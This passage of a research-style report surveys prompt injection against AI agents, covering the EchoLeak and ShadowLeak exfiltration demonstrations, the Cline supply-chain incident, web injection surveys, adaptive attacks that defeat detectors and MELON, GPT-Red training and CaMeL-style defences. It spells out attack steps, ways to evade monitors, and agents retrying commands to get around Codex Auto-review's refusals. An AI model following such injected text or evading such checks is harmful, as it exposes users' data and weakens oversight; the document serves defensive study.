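Chen measured ordinary compaction in commercial and open-source frameworks, not the effect of these tuned instructions. It is therefore unknown whether wording that works on one harness's summariser would work on another's, even if both use the same model.

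There is also no direct test of whether attacks that weaken a standing instruction by filling the context transfer between models. The studies of long contexts gave several models similar padding and compared the results, but none searched for the most damaging padding on one model and then tried it on another. Gamage's results suggest that such padding might not transfer well, since the same harmless tool descriptions lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule by 50 percentage points in Qwen but by 23 in Mistral.

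Pulipaka and colleagues' trials on commercial assistants show that an attack on stored memories can carry over from an experiment to a real product. The trials don't show how often a document tuned on one model would plant a memory in another, or whether the second model would later act on it.

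## Have these weaknesses been exploited outside the laboratory?

Attackers have used prompt injection outside the laboratory, but few cases are confirmed, and the best-documented one did little harm. In January 2026, somebody put instructions for an AI agent in a bug report for the coding tool Cline. Three weeks later, an unauthorised version of Cline installed another program on its users' computers. No well-documented case depended on a tokenizer fault or on an attacker making an agent forget a rule.

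News reports use the word "attack" for very different kinds of evidence, which fall into four grades.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on a live product | A researcher made a real product misbehave in a test | EchoLeak, ShadowLeak |
| Hostile content in the wild | Somebody put instructions where other people's agents would read them | Injections in web pages, links that plant memories |
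| Confirmed attack | Somebody broke into a system without permission | Cline |
| Confirmed harm | Somebody lost data, money or control of a computer | Cline, on a small scale |

### EchoLeak, a demonstration

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files, send confidential data to an outsider. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the steps:

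1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions read like an ordinary request to her, so Microsoft's injection filter misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about her work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts an image in its answer, with the confidential data in the image's web address. Copilot normally removes outside links, but its filter overlooked one way of writing them.
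4. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. The app blocks unknown websites, so the request goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the app trusts.

This is called a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click anything, though she does have to use Copilot.

Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. Both companies published details on 11 June 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, but the only known extraction was in the researchers' own tests.

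*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores are estimates of how much damage an attack could do, and are not evidence that one has happened.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Hidden text in an email made the tool search the user's inbox and visit a web address with what it found written into the address. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August, again with no evidence of victims. A 2026 Microsoft advisory describes another Copilot flaw in nearly the same words as the EchoLeak advisory, and Microsoft had already fixed that one too.

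### Cline, a confirmed attack

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its developers used a separate agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands.

The sorting agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared temporary storage with the program that published Cline's nightly releases. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that an attacker who got the agent to run a program could replace files in that storage. The release program would then load those files and expose its publishing credentials.

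The dates below come from the post-mortem and two other accounts. Khan (2026) describes in *Clinejection* how he found and reported the flaw, and Bargury (2026) uses public records to reconstruct the attack in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no answer, despite several reminders |
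| 28 January | An unknown person files a bug report with instructions in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong publishing credential |
| 10 February | Somebody tells Khan anonymously that they have working credentials, and he warns Cline |
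| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Somebody uses the remaining credential to publish Cline 2.3.0. Cline replaces it about eight hours later |

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added command that installed OpenClaw, the agent program from the Yue incident. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. The harm was limited to a stolen credential and unwanted software on users' computers.

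The incident could have been much worse because, as Khan points out, the credentials for nightly releases could also publish Cline's editor extension, which had about 5 million installations. Cline replaced the extension's credentials on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions of the extension.

The evidence that prompt injection started the attack is strong but indirect. Bargury recovered the title of the deleted bug report from a public archive, and its wording closely followed Khan's tests. In those tests, on a copy of Cline's system, the agent obeyed the injected instructions every time. But none of the three accounts includes a log of the real agent obeying the title on 28 January, and Khan describes prompt injection only as the most obvious route.

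Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the Arena competition, but two things probably made the attack on Cline easier. The harness inserted the title directly into the agent's prompt, so it wasn't marked as outside text, as a tool result would be. The title also asked the agent to install a helper program, which looked like routine preparation.

Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter showing that the attack would work. The same account had just tested a practice system that the company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and the added software, OpenClaw, was harmless. But neither Cline nor the people who received OpenClaw had given permission, so this was still an attack.

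Cline has since removed its AI sorting agents, stopped using shared storage in release programs and replaced its long-lived credentials for this publishing channel. It now tests old credentials to see whether they still work, instead of relying on a management page.

### Injections on the open web

The largest survey of web pages found thousands of injections, but very few were designed to steal anything. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or about one host in 87,000. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. The table groups the injections by purpose, and some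 appear under more than one.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
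| Extract secrets or system prompts | 13 | 10 |

Many of these site owners were defending themselves against AI systems that collect their content. But the disruptive group included 157 injections with commands, some of which would delete files or databases if an agent with the necessary tools followed them.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. In 5,200 runs, the models followed the injection about 1.6% of the time. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. Among the four formats, the rate was highest for plain text, at 3.9%. Converting a page to plain text removes clues that the instruction was hidden. The models had no tools, so a successful injection usually led to something like an answer in German rather than a theft.

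Google reported similar findings in April 2026 from the same public archive, which adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The company searched for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to keep agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the injections seemed to be experiments or jokes, and few used advanced techniques.

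Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't give the underlying counts or test whether the injections worked, so the figure shows growing interest but not how many agents were at risk.

Some attempts found later have a clearer criminal purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. These pages show that people are attempting such attacks, but not that any agent has sent money.

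### Links that plant memories

Ordinary businesses are also trying to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) warned in February about "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. So many companies did this partly because there are free tools for making the buttons.

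Unlike the poisoned documents in the laboratory studies of memory, these links deliver their text as the user's own message. A model trained to prioritize users' messages over documents is therefore less likely to ignore it.

The count covers only prompts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the memory. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The warning is therefore good evidence that the marketing practice is widespread, but it doesn't show how many recommendations the practice has changed.

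### Tokenizer faults and forced forgetting

None of these cases involved a glitch token, an unusual split or a forged reserved token. The Cline title was in plain English, and the EchoLeak email got past the filter because it read like a normal business email. In Khodayari and colleagues' survey, 99% of the injections simply told the model to do a different task.

Nor did any case involve an attacker deliberately making an agent lose a rule. Yue's agent may have lost one, but nobody was attacking it. The closest examples are attempts to overload AI systems. Some of the injections in the survey were requests for enough text to exhaust a model's context window, and Google found a page that sends an endless stream of text to any agent that opens it. These attempts were apparently meant to waste resources or cause errors, not to remove a particular instruction.

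This absence is only weak evidence that attackers don't use these methods. Both surveys searched for typical English phrases, so they would miss an attack that relied on strange tokens or on a long but harmless document. If an agent broke a rule after compaction, its operator would probably treat the failure as a bug. Still, attackers have little need for these methods while plain instructions work.

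### Why incident counts mislead

Published counts can exaggerate the problem because they often include demonstrations and attempts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes the work of four research teams as "four July attacks". Google found pages that could try to manipulate agents, but AI News (2026) reported that such pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents. Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies, but an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reported "over 50 companies".

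The Cline case led to a similar error. The unauthorised version had about 4,000 downloads, which the headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) equates with compromised machines. But automated systems also download packages, and one computer can download the same package twice. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

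Automatic detection adds false alarms. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point in which detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. Suppose a share r of prompts contain a real injection, and a detector catches a share t of those but also flags a share f of harmless prompts. The share it flags is

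r × t + (1 − r) × f.

If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.9% of harmless prompts, it flags about 1% of all prompts, ten times the true rate. Check Point's detector may be much better than this, but the share of prompts a detector flags is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. In Khodayari and colleagues' web archive, more than half of the phrase matches were not injections, often because the page was only discussing them.

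Counts also miss real attacks, especially quiet ones. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim would have seen at most a broken image. ShadowLeak sent stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have no record of the theft. Web surveys can't cover private emails or pages behind a login, and they can miss injections that a website shows only to agents. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes disguised injections that a phrase search could easily miss.

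Even a public attack can be hard to find in the records. The title of the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes the Cline incident as an unauthorised release and doesn't mention prompt injection, so a count of prompt-injection attacks based on titles would leave it out. Cline had also told Khan that its credentials were safe, and six days later somebody used one. If the attacker had kept the stolen credential and published nothing, the incident might never have been recorded.

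## Which defences hold up when attackers adapt to them?

The defences that hold up best limit what an agent can do once hostile text has fooled it, but they also stop it from doing some legitimate work. Training makes models much harder to fool, and detectors catch many attacks, but a capable attacker who can keep trying often gets past both.

Many defences looked stronger than they were when their developers first tested them, because the tests used existing attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the text with knowledge of the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

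In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote a batch of attack texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The table lists some of the defences against prompt injection.

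| Defence | What it does | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text for signs of an attack | Above 90% |
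| PIGuard | Scans text for signs of an attack | 71% |
| MELON | Checks whether the agent would take the same action for a different request | 76–95% |

Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already run a similar test on eight defences for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one.

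The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study had plenty of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence score, which a dishonest supplier couldn't see. The results show that working attacks exist, but not that a typical attacker would find them.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Nasr and colleagues compare Meta SecAlign's failure to earlier experience with image recognition, where training a model on a fixed set of attacks did little to protect it from new ones. Those models became meaningfully more robust only when the attacks kept adapting to them during training.

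OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, applies this idea to agents on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe what happens in each round of its training:

1. The training program chooses a task, such as searching an inbox, and a defending model to do it.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could put text, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting private data sent out.
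3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.

Both models learn from the result, so once the defenders can resist one trick, GPT-Red has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow range of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders at once. The variety of attacks also matters when training defenders. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack.

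OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it sells. Its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that attacks imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, and the later GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. OpenAI says this training did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities. The main drawback is the computing power needed to train GPT-Red, which was about as much as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent GPT-5 models.

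### Why an outside benchmark still finds failures

Between Sol and Astra, the failure rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Astra still failed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's figure is an average per attempt. If each attempt succeeded 0.21% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

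1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 3.1%.

Repetition alone therefore can't explain the 8.5%. The attacks in the outside benchmark must also have been more effective against Astra than GPT-Red's average attempt. That is plausible, because the outside attacks were written by people and had already worked on some model, while GPT-Red's average probably includes early drafts. The internal test also resembles Astra's training more closely than the outside benchmark does.

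Wallace and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6 suggest the same thing. They trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with several datasets and every task in which an agent writes code. In these tests, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, compared with more than 97% on several of OpenAI's other benchmarks. Scoring errors sometimes make a perfect result impossible, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

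GPT-Red's attacks are also limited. In each task it can change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and Wallace and colleagues accept that people may devise kinds of attack that it doesn't produce. Within those limits it is a realistic threat. After practising on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. The message that worked included false details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator.

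### A stronger attacker in November 2026

The best recent adaptive test is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 AI agents to search for each injection. The agents worked in pairs, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent could test 20 texts on the target, or 320 in total.

In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user asks for a tutoring session, and the injected text has to make the agent record blood pressure and heart rate readings. The table shows how often the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded.

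| Target model | Success within 150 attempts | Success within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Three weaker Gemini attackers did not break Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. A developer who tested Argon only with those attackers could have concluded that it was immune. Argon may have had an advantage attacking a copy of itself, but its general ability probably matters more, because it was also the strongest of the four Gemini attackers against every other model. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was better than the weaker attackers at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task.

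The attacks were easier because their goals were harmless, which gave the model no reason to refuse on security grounds, and because Google had turned off its protections outside the Gemini models. With those protections on and malicious goals from AgentDojo, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios. But that attacker was limited to 25 attempts per scenario, so the protections may not explain the low success rate. The harmless goals are fairly realistic for the invoice agent, because a payment is a routine action. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on training alone.

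An adaptive test can also fail because the attack is poor. *RAISED* (2026) describes another way of training agents to resist injections and tries to test it with an attack that learns from its successes. Against most of the models, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and leaves the question open.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

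A harness can also check text and actions separately from the main model. An incoming check scans each tool result before the agent reads it, and an outgoing check examines each action before the agent takes it. Removing invisible characters from a document is a simple incoming check, but it doesn't stop an attack written in plain English.

Detectors stop many attacks, but they stop fewer when the attacker adapts or keeps trying. In a test of ten defences, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o mini. When a program adjusted the attacks over a small number of attempts, they succeeded 28.0% of the time. A more thorough search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same detector, though their setup differed. Anthropic's probes sharply cut the success rate of single attempts, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in nearly every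 scenario.

Detectors fail because an effective injection can look like an ordinary office note. One of Nasr and colleagues' examples is written as a company policy that anyone who moves a meeting must delete a certain temporary file. A detector strict enough to flag that note would also flag many real policies.

MELON checks the agent's actions instead. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent calls the same tool both times, MELON attributes the call to the outside text, since the user's request was missing from the second run. Without information about how the defence worked, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time. With that information, it found instructions that took effect only in the normal run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

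Combining two checks helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose the incoming check misses a share a of attacks and the outgoing check misses a share b. The share that gets past both is

a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each check misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only 1% get through. If ρ is 0.5, 5.5% get through. If both checks miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and one of the checks is useless.

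If both checks use language models that read the supplier's words, they are likely to miss the same attacks, because a false approval that convinces one model may also convince the other. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by keeping only the texts that pass both checks. Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors, and their attacks still worked. False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly stops a different 1% of honest invoices, the firm has to sort out 2%.

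An outgoing check is more independent if it uses information the attacker can't write, such as the firm's own list of approved suppliers. It also has to work when the agent it supervises tries to get around it. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model can block certain commands. When OpenAI tested how agents react to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. The test doesn't show how often Auto-review recognises an injected command.

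### A plan that hostile text can't change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on the design of the system instead of the model's judgement. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a simple example in which a user wants to send Bob a message about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a group chat. CaMeL handles it like this:

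1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends him "Meeting at 3pm".
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the chat messages.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, looks through the messages and returns an email address.
4. The software labels the address with its source and with who may see it.
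5. Before sending the message, the software checks those labels against the operator's security policies, which are also short programs.

Suppose an attacker has posted an instruction in the chat to delete the user's files. The instruction may affect the reading model's output, but that model can't delete anything. The program has no step that deletes files, and the planning model can't add one in response to the instruction because it never receives it.

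The attacker can still try to make the reading model return the wrong address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses a similar email and shows that if a policy requires the subject and body to come from trusted sources, hostile text can't change either of them but can change the recipient. The operator could also forbid untrusted recipients, but then the agent couldn't send Bob's message, because his address comes from the chat.

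In the invoice case, the program could extract the supplier, amount and account number from each invoice, check the supplier against the approved list, and refer anything above €5,000 to the employee. The model may fail to follow a rule pinned in its context, but here code enforces the limit, so a sentence in an invoice claiming that the manager has approved the payment would have no effect.

The supplier can still influence which steps run, because the program uses an amount he wrote to choose between paying and asking. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering. CaMeL allows it because the program contained both steps from the start.

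### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to several others. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any data, so the agent can't add a step if the data turn out to require one, as an ordinary agent could.

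They also measured security on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. The table shows how often 949 injected attacks succeeded on each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

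GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this evidence alone CaMeL would not be worth using with it. But the attacks were fixed, and the reason to use CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their results show how well it protects the plan, not the data that passes through it.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL on individual agents all worked the same way. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a colleague to be sent a summary of job applicants, and the applicant database contained a hostile instruction. One agent read the database, a second summarised the result, and a third received the summary as part of its instructions. The third treated the whole text as the user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Compaction creates the same problem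 when a harness inserts a summary as a user message.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by blocking any instruction that contains text from a tool. It lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' own extension, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. An operator can state a rule such as

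Always(isolate a computer ⇒ the security team has approved it),

and the software looks for any route through the plan that breaks it. If it finds one, it rejects the plan and shows the planning model the route, so that the model can write a better plan. The check may also reject some safe plans, because it allows for every possible number of repetitions of a loop.

None of these versions removes CaMeL's basic assumptions. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences for agents, points out that CaMeL needs an honest user and correct policies, and that several permitted steps may together cause a leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the time a program takes to run can reveal secret data. Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe a flaw in the current software that can leave a value labelled as trusted even though untrusted text helped determine it.

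Benchmarks may understate how much such defences limit agents in practice. Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers on prompt injection and found that the usual tests consist mainly of tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. A defence that ignores all outside text does well on those tests, but real agents often have to rely on what they read, for example by following a configuration file or choosing the next step based on a document's contents.

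Wang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with five kinds of task that depend on outside text, and tested eight defences on it. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions made it up to three times as expensive to run, or refused so early that it couldn't do complex work. The review also found that none of the 41 defence papers tried to stop attacks that merely prevent an agent from working. A supplier might therefore be able to delay a competitor's invoice even in a system that never pays the wrong person.

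### Permission limits and human confirmation

Permission limits are easier to add to an existing agent than a fixed plan. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tests the permission system Progent but leaves out CaMeL, which uses a fixed plan, on one benchmark because fitting CaMeL to it would have meant replacing the core of the defence. With Progent, the model can still choose each step as it works, provided the step is on a list of permitted actions.

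Progent's developers attacked their own system and reported that roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The results are encouraging because the tests assumed a careless user who approved every change to the permissions, but the rates come from the developers' own attacks. The system is also vulnerable because a language model writes and updates the permissions that ordinary software enforces. An attacker who influences that model can get their own action permitted.

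The remaining defence is to ask the user. TechRepublic recommends requiring human approval for payments, data exports and destructive actions. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask. It tested this policy in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table shows how often the agents caused different kinds of harm.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
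|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. It made much less difference to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with such actions, and it didn't reduce how often Astra sent data to the wrong place. These tests mostly measure an agent's own mistakes, so the policy might help less against an attacker.

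A payment tool that won't send money until an employee clicks a button is safer than a written policy, because the agent can't skip the approval. Wang and colleagues note that involving people slows the agent down, so a firm will probably want to require approval only for larger or unusual payments. The employee also needs to see the account number and amount that the tool will use, since an agent misled by a false invoice may describe the payment wrongly.
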